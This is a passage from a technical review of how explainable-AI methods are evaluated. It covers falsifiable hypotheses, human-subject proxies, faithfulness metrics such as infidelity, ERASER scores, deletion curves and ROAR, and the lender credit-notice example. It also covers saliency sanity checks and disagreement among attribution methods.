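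An experiment at the right level is of little use if no result could count against the claim. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition, striking pictures and single examples. They want researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and they show how to strengthen one about neurons in a network that respond to a particular feature, such as curves:

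1. **Very weak:** these neurons are the foundation of how the network works. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
2. **Weak:** if responding to particular features is important, such neurons should exist. This could be false, but finding the neurons would not show that the network needs them.
3. **Average:** switching off such neurons lowers the network's accuracy. This is a claim about cause and effect.
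4. **Strong:** switching off curve neurons lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how strongly each neuron prefers curves. If the network instead represents curves by patterns across many neurons, removing such a pattern should do more damage.

The same approach works for explanations meant for users. The claim that heat maps help radiologists is too vague to refute, but an experiment could refute the claim that radiologists with heat maps catch more of the model's errors than radiologists who see only its output. A third group that sees heat maps unrelated to the model would strengthen the test, because any picture might make people look more carefully. Leavitt and Morcos recommend meaningful baselines for this reason, and cite experiments in which some heat maps hardly changed after researchers randomised the network's parameters.

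Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, found that genomics researchers rarely report results that could count against an explanation method. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. In 86%, researchers used only one explanation method, and in nearly half they judged the results by eye. Only 2.81% included laboratory experiments to validate the explanations. Most papers reported one to three successes and typically did not say whether other cases had failed. Zhou and colleagues easily found convincing examples even on tasks where the methods almost never located the true binding site in the DNA. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that work on causal mechanisms inside networks comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable.

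### Reusing a proxy on another task

The best evidence that a proxy can apply in more than one setting comes from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), by Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim. Participants used sets of if-then rules to answer questions about meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. They predicted the system's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or said whether a change in the facts would alter the answer. Of 900 recruits, 367 met the conditions for inclusion.

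Each additional concept in the rules added about 6 seconds to the response time and each extra line about 1 second, while repeating a variable made no reliable difference. Of the 21 effects that were statistically significant for meals, medicines or both, 19 clearly went in the same direction for both, and the other two were inconclusive for medicines. The effects on response time were also consistent across the three kinds of question.

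This supports using the number of concepts as a proxy for how quickly people can apply a set of rules, but not for how accurately, because complexity had no clear effect on accuracy. The meal and medicine questions also had the same logical structure with different words, so the agreement between their results is not very surprising. Giving a recurring combination of conditions its own name made people slower than writing it out each time. One might have expected the opposite, which shows why proxies need testing.

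Faithfulness scores have done less well as a proxy for understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a classifier of time series, so they knew exactly which part of each series determined the output. They showed 200 people highlighted regions that overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted the output less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Improving a method from 55% to 70% might therefore not help users. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) likewise found, across three real-world scenarios, that faithfulness scores poorly predicted how useful heat maps were to people. Faithfulness still matters for its own sake, because people who understand an unfaithful explanation come away with a wrong idea of how the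 model works.

Results from simplified tasks may not carry over to real ones. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked some people to predict a simulated AI's judgements about the fat content of meals, and others to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's help. The explanations were either similar meals or lists of ingredients. Most of those predicting the AI preferred the similar meals, while most of those making their own decisions preferred the ingredients. People predicting the AI were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. But when the AI was wrong, people making their own decisions were right 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients, a difference that the prediction task had not revealed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation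 to predict the AI, but can ignore it when making their own decisions.

Even on a real task, a test's result can depend on its set-up. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a new version of an earlier study of e-commerce fraud detection, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), with conditions closer to actual use. The new study reached "drastically different conclusions" and found no evidence that the three methods it tested added anything useful.

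In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) tried to collect human judgements once and reuse them. Ten people outlined the most important region in each of 100 images, and experts marked the key words in articles. LIME's explanations had a precision of 0.39 against the outlines, meaning people had marked only about 39% of what LIME highlighted. Mohseni and Ragan attributed this to LIME highlighting irrelevant regions. But if the image model relied on the background, a faithful explanation would highlight it and get a low score. Researchers can therefore reuse the benchmark to measure plausibility, but not faithfulness.

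### Whether anyone has built the matrix

Nobody seems to have built the matrix that Doshi-Velez and Kim described, although some projects resemble parts of it. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks attribution methods on many formal metrics but includes no human tasks. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) links 60 actions that users take to 12 categories of information in explanations. This mapping could help define the matrix's rows and columns, but it contains no performance scores.

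A matrix of 50 tasks and 20 methods would be expensive to fill. With 50 people per entry, about the size of each group in Baer and colleagues' experiment, it would take 50,000 participants if nobody took part twice, and many would have to be doctors, lawyers or other experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that shared collections of real problems, linked to experts employed to test methods on them, would make this manageable. The entries would also need a common scale, so that researchers could compare an improvement in diagnosis with one in detecting discrimination. In the fraud studies, the conclusions changed with the set-up even though the task was nominally the same, so "fraud detection" might need several rows.

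Simulated users could reduce the cost of evaluation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to do a user's task with different explanations, then compared the results with human performance in three use cases. The algorithms did better with explanations that helped people than with ones that didn't. But someone still has to design a simulation for each new use, and *How can I choose an explainer?* cautions that simulated users often reflect their developers' intuitions and may behave differently from real users.

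Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose starting from the factors, by asking users in a field what kind of explanation they need and then designing a method to produce it. A chemist might ask for the part of a molecule that accounts for its classification. This could avoid thousands of experiments, but it depends on users knowing what will help them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, most of the people who judged meals preferred the explanations with which they caught fewer of the AI's errors.

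Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field needs this now, even though deep-learning methods worked long before there was a theory of them. They point out that deep-learning researchers could see accuracy improving on shared benchmarks, while researchers working on explanations still have no clear measure of progress.

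## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers cannot check an explanation of a black-box model against a known correct one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to the model would not need an explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the parts of an input that the explanation marks as important, running the model again, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

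These tests are functionally grounded because they need no human subjects, and there are many of them. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) reports that one software library, Quantus, offers over 30 metrics for explanations, and that researchers disagree on which properties matter most.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

All three measures use a score $s(x)$ for how strongly the model supports the output in question, such as the probability of the predicted class.

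Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity as a test of feature attributions. It treats the attribution as a forecast of how much the score will fall when the input changes, and measures how wrong the forecast is:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $I$ is a change subtracted from the input, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the researcher draws the changes. Lower values are better, and zero means that every forecast was right.

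The result depends on $\mu$. In the lender's model from the first section, the applicant scored 5 points, and the Shapley values were 3 for low income and 2 for the past default. Another attribution might give 4 for low income and 3 for the past default, the points the applicant would lose if each feature were removed on its own.

| Change to the applicant | Actual fall in score | Forecast from 3 and 2 | Forecast from 4 and 3 |
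|---|---|---|---|
| Remove low income | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Remove past default | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove both | 5 | 5 | 7 |

If the researcher removes one feature at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 1 and the rival has 0. If the researcher always removes both, the Shapley values have 0 and the rival has 4. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the best attribution depends on the changes the researcher chooses. Gradients are best for tiny changes to single features, single-feature removal is best when $\mu$ removes features one by one, and Shapley values are best for a particular weighting of feature groups. They present this as an advantage, because one formula covers many methods and users can choose the changes they care about. However, a researcher can also choose changes that favour a preferred method.

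The other two measures test a rationale, a set of features $R$ that an explanation names as important without giving them numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for models that classify text:

$$\mathrm{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The input $x^{R}$ contains only the words in the rationale, and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains everything else. Suppose a model gives a film review a 95% probability of being positive. If the rationale alone gets 90%, sufficiency is 0.05, and if the review without the rationale gets 40%, comprehensiveness is 0.55. Low sufficiency is good because it means the rationale was nearly enough to produce the prediction, and high comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the rationale.

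An explanation that includes every word has perfect sufficiency, so these scores are only comparable between explanations of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues test an attribution by taking its highest-ranked words as the rationale and averaging the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, apply the same two ideas to images, a few pixels at a time. For the deletion curve, they remove pixels from most to least important and plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. A good explanation makes the probability drop quickly, so the area under the curve is small. For the insertion curve, they start without the image's details and restore pixels in the same order. A good explanation makes the probability rise quickly, so the area is large. Neither curve relies on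 human outlines of the important region. Such outlines, like Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark, can measure plausibility but not faithfulness.

A pixel must have some colour, so "removing" it means replacing it with something. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that the replacement can itself act as evidence. Restoring an oval region on a plain background, for example, creates a sharp outline that the network may classify as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion curve from a blurred copy of the image, which avoids such sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good network can infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

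The two curves also favour different kinds of heat map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharply concentrated maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add more secondary evidence early on. It recommends deletion because the first images on that curve are still close to the real one, whereas insertion starts from an image far from it.

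### Inputs unlike the training data

If a network was trained on whole photographs, one with half its pixels painted grey is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and nobody knows how the network should respond to it. If the probability falls, the explanation may have identified the pixels the network relied on, or the network may just be reacting to an unusual image.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Missing information can therefore account for at most about 13 of the roughly 76 percentage points lost by the original network.

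A better replacement may not solve this. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores on over 2,000 images. The rankings changed a great deal when they switched between replacements such as noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. Insertion rankings were steadier, but that was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, so methods scored well mostly by quickly making a strange image look normal again.

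They also proved that the problem arises for linear models, whose workings are fully visible. For example, suppose a model outputs $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input is $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 1$. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by 10 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ should rank first. Adding 0.5 of noise to a feature changes the output by 1 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ should rank first. The first test favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, and the second favours the plain gradient.

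Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual replacements they tested removed the information in an image while keeping the image ordinary. Replacements that removed more information produced stranger images. With most replacements, the network still confidently predicted some class when nothing was left of the original. For each network, they instead generate a replacement image that leaves the second-to-last layer inactive. This improves the trade-off, but it makes the test depend on another optimisation procedure.

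### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues took a different approach, which they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with an average colour, at several levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each level.
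4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

The new networks are trained on altered images, so altered test images now resemble their training data. If accuracy still falls faster than it does under random removal, the attribution probably identified informative pixels.

They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using a ranking that put those 4 last. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

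Surprisingly, on all three datasets of real photographs, gradient maps and two popular refinements, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than random removal, and usually did worse. Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random removal.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this comparison. ROAR removes pixels from the highest attribution down, so those with large negative attributions stay in the picture. A negative attribution means that a pixel counts against the predicted class, often because it is stronger evidence for a similar one. Once the best evidence is gone, a new network can learn to use these pixels. When Cai and colleagues removed pixels in order of the attribution's size, ignoring its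 sign, integrated gradients did better than random removal in their illustration. Hooker and colleagues had also found that squaring the attributions, which discards the sign, made the basic methods slightly better than random. So at least part of the poor result probably came from the order of removal.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the others and measure how much accuracy remains. Hooker and colleagues had already tried this, but all the explanation methods scored within a narrow range, so the test is a weak way to choose between them. Cai and colleagues also suggest retraining only the network's final layer, which can be about 100 times faster and leaves most of the original model unchanged.

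That helps with a more basic objection. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one the attribution describes. If two features carry the same information and the original model used only one, removing that one may not hurt the retrained model, because it can learn to use the other. A perfectly faithful explanation would then get a poor score.

Retraining can also let the new network learn from the removal itself. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must identify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the test paints it over. The new network can then find the answer from the position of the painted patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation appears to have failed. The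 paper's alternative, ROAD, fills the gap with noisy estimates of the missing pixels so that the gap's shape is hard to detect. ROAD gave more consistent rankings and needed no retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished heat maps without using the model or the data. These changes could not add any information about the model, but they often improved the maps' ROAR scores, apparently because ROAR favours blurry maps. The same pattern appeared with ROAD.

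### When two measures disagree

Even without any of these technical problems, two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model has three features and computes

$$s = 0.9\,\max(a, b) + 0.1\,c$$

All three features equal 1, so the score is 1. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Features $a$ and $b$ are substitutes because either one alone contributes the full 0.9.

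| Features named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If an explanation may name only one feature, $a$ scores best on sufficiency and $c$ scores best on comprehensiveness. If it may name two, $a$ and $c$ score best on sufficiency, while $a$ and $b$ score best on comprehensiveness. We know the formula exactly, so strange inputs and measurement error don't explain the disagreement. Feature $a$ is nearly enough to produce the score by itself, but removing only $a$ doesn't lower the score.

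Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity can also disagree with both measures. They construct one model, one input and three attributions for which each of the three measures ranks a different attribution first. The model has only four on-off features, and switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, so the measures can disagree even on a simple model.

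Similar reversals occur in practice. DeYoung and colleagues compared gradients with attention weights as explanations of the same models on seven text datasets. On five of them, gradients were better on comprehensiveness and attention was better on sufficiency. The gaps were often small. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, and sufficiency was 0.112 and 0.097. LIME beat both gradients and attention on both measures in six of the seven datasets, so the measures sometimes agree. But LIME may have had an advantage, because it relies on deleting words and recording the output, which is very close to how the measures are calculated.

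### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures disagree because they test different claims. They write each measure in a common form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,]$$

For an explanation $e$ of the output at $x$, someone has to choose a set of comparisons $\nu$, an assessment rule $\ell$ and an aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which to run the model. The assessment rule decides which responses count in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation rule combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, including these:

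| Measure | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | A small squared error in the forecast | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random groups of features replaced | Larger falls for groups with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | A large fall in the score | None needed |
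| Sufficiency | The named features alone | A high remaining score | None needed |
| Insertion | Images with more and more top-ranked pixels restored | A high score | Weighted mean over the steps |

ROAR does not fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

They consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. People might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. They might share a concept but make it precise in different ways. Or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second reason. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that only a definite claim can be accurate. An explanation that names $a$ leaves unclear whether the score depends on $a$ or whether $a$ is enough to produce it. In the example above, the first claim is false and the second is nearly true.

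On this view, no measure is correct in general, and whoever picks one has to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used. The justification can draw on three kinds of reason: what the explanation is supposed to explain, what the rules governing it require, and what purpose it serves.

### The credit notice

US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a way to select those reasons when a machine-learning model is used. The method groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among these factors, and gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

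Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to adopting a measure of faithfulness, because it ranks possible notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation that uses the approved applicant's values as replacements. The lender's choices therefore need the same justification as the choices behind any other measure.

One of these choices is the reference applicant. The Wells Fargo researchers discuss several options, but their illustration uses someone at a favourable level, the 75th percentile, on every variable. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference who only just qualifies, because the notice should explain why the applicant was refused instead of approved and where the application fell short. A comparison with an outstanding applicant may draw attention to weaknesses that would not have prevented approval.

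How to treat interactions is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
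|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

The two interacting factors split their joint effect and get 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries instead. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either missed payments or inquiries. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

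Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the notices differently here too. The four factors together add 9.5. Missed payments and inquiries add 5.5 on their own, more than any other pair, so the bank's notice scores highest on sufficiency. Removing missed payments and high utilisation would take away 7, compared with 5.5 for the pair in the bank's notice, so a notice that names utilisation instead of inquiries scores higher on comprehensiveness. A lender has a reason to choose the first notice if it wants to show what was enough to produce most of the risk, and the second if it wants to help the applicant find a consequential error.

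Shanklin and colleagues point out that lenders cannot always rank factors by the effect of correcting each one. The method fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. The features $a$ and $b$ in the earlier formula have the same structure. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. They conclude that the purpose of the notice gives good grounds for choosing a reference close to the approval threshold, but does not settle how to treat interactions.

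### Whether the metrics are unreliable

Other researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study in which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues judged some fidelity metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues also cite researchers who doubt whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for explanations of graph neural networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises an influential earlier test in which Tomsett and colleagues found that popular metrics correlate only weakly with each other. An explanation method that ranks first on one metric often ranks last on another, and some results depend heavily on settings that the metrics' inventors had not documented.

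Weak correlation alone does not show that the metrics are bad, because they may measure different things. If sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, we should expect them to disagree whenever a model has features that can replace one another.

But some of the failures above are hard to explain this way. Blurring a heat map adds no information about the model, so the explanation's use cannot justify the higher ROAR score. The same is true when a network finds the answer from the shape of a painted patch. These are errors in measuring something everyone agrees on, and better procedures can reduce them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes another such error. Attribution methods spread their scores over words differently, so a test that removes words in proportion to these scores can remove more information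 for one method than for another. The paper proposes a correction for the expected information loss.

Shanklin and colleagues concede that the choice of replacement value may be part of the claim or a source of error, depending on the setting. In lending, the natural choice is to use values from a successful application, since the applicant wants to know how theirs differs from one. For a photograph, it is hard to think of a reason to prefer grey over noise, so a ranking that depends on which is used is probably unstable. Their approach therefore seems more useful for credit notices than for heat maps. Even in lending, mixing one person's values with another's can produce an application that no real person would submit, and the model's score for it may be unreliable.

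Recent tests also suggest that scores don't carry over well between datasets. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied LIME, SHAP and single-feature removal to several types of model on 32 datasets. They measured faithfulness, stability under small changes to the input, and complexity. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset and was not always related to how well the model predicted. A bank therefore can't assume that a method with good faithfulness scores on a public benchmark will be faithful on its own loan data.

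Many researchers now treat the metrics as partial evidence. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, use deletion, insertion and a region-based variant on medical images, but regard them as complementary rather than definitive evidence of what a model relies on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends testing each method with several metrics and reporting where their results conflict.

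This is better than relying on a single score, but a lender with two conflicting results still has to decide which notice to send. Shanklin and colleagues' approach helps more here because it requires the lender to state what the notice claims and why the chosen comparisons test that claim. It would be best to do this before running the tests, because different attributions minimise infidelity for different changes to the input. A lender who chooses the changes afterwards may be able to find a version of the metric that favours the notice it already wanted to send.

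## Where feature-attribution methods fail

Choosing a measure to suit the purpose, as in the credit-notice example, doesn't help much if the attribution method has a deeper fault, and researchers have reported several. Some heat maps hardly change when someone scrambles the network they are supposed to explain. Popular methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Methods such as SHAP cannot in general show whether raising a feature's value would raise the output, and nearly all methods give credit to features that are unrelated to the outcome. Critics have questioned these findings, and some of the findings reflect what people expect from the methods more than faults in the methods themselves.

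### Heat maps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks the outlines in a photograph. An edge detector involves no trained network, so its output can't explain one. They proposed two tests to catch methods that behave like edge detectors.

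The weight test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the heat map at each stage with the original. The label test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a second network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network has only memorised its examples and does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces similar heat maps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, those maps cannot show what the correctly trained network learned. For instance, if heat maps of CT scans stayed the same after a network was retrained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, they would not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

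| Method | How it makes the map | Result of the weight test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the score at each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients at an internal layer | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM | Almost no change |
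| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the outline stays |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a baseline image and the real one, multiplied by the difference between them | Signs change, but the outline stays |

The last two methods are hard to classify. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the bird in the original photograph was still visible in their maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value remained similar. However, the ranking by signed value lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the bird's outline survived because multiplying by the input copies the picture's structure into the map. They also found that the conclusions about images did not carry over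 directly to text.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a sanity check depends on the images. In a standard handwritten-digit dataset, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a map might reasonably highlight it whether or not the network has been trained. They built tasks in which the maps for trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the check. They judged this mostly by eye from example images, which is weak evidence for a general claim but enough to show that guided backpropagation maps can depend on what the network has learned.

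Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with the weight test itself. One is that it rewards noise. A common measure of the similarity between two maps, $A$ and $B$, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so they have an advantage.

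The other problem is that the weight test starts at the output layer. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some similarity between the two maps is therefore correct. Binder and colleagues also ran a test that covers parts of the image with blurred patches, in which guided backpropagation did substantially better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This roughly reverses the weight test's ranking, although tests that remove parts of an image have the problems described in the previous section.

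These objections weaken the test more as a way to rank methods than as a way to detect complete failure. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer, so the similarity cannot be due to lower layers that kept their trained weights. Someone looking at such a map for an ordinary photograph therefore could not tell whether the network had learned anything.

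Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One version randomises the network from the input upwards and reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. The largest gap in similarity between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Another version drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map becomes more disordered once the whole network is random.

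The test is still used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the measures of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic, citing Binder and colleagues' criticism. In that paper, the maps SplitLRP produced before and after a network's last three layers were randomised had a rank correlation of about 1.00. Under Adebayo and colleagues' rule, this result would count heavily against SplitLRP, but it isn't decisive because the lower layers were intact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for a given task. If Binder and colleagues are right, passing is necessary only when the whole network is randomised.

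### Methods that contradict one another

Feature-attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports a data scientist's example of a refused loan, where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The team interviewed 25 data scientists from US technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used more than one explanation method and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared whether methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but didn't mind if the numbers differed, because different methods use different scales.

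The team turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features are prior offences, age and time in jail, and another's are age, prior offences and sex. The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Other measures consider signs or compare the order of features the user selects.

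Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input), gradient × input and integrated gradients. On a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk groups from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On news text, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across single pixels.

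Some of this disagreement is to be expected. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two methods estimate contribution, so a feature can score high on one and low on the other, and both scores can be right. This difference doesn't explain every conflict, though, and a user who only wants to know "the important features" can't tell whether it explains a particular one.

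The team also showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, they said LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, so it could hide the surprising behaviour that someone needs to find.

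Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses involved arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. These responses came from the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, five didn't know what to do and two suggested fidelity metrics. The sample is too small to estimate how common each habit is, but the result fits the low rate of formal checking that Moshkovitz and colleagues later found.

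One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement they accept. This might produce models that are easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so their faithfulness still needs to be tested.

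A single method can also rank features differently after the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 training runs on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the ratio first in the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

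They also gave a computer-checked proof that better engineering cannot remove the problem. If two features carry similar information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. Any ranking of the two features must either change between the models or be wrong about one of them. The only alternative is to leave the features tied. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models does this, and it cuts the rate of reversals among features that really differ to below 1%.

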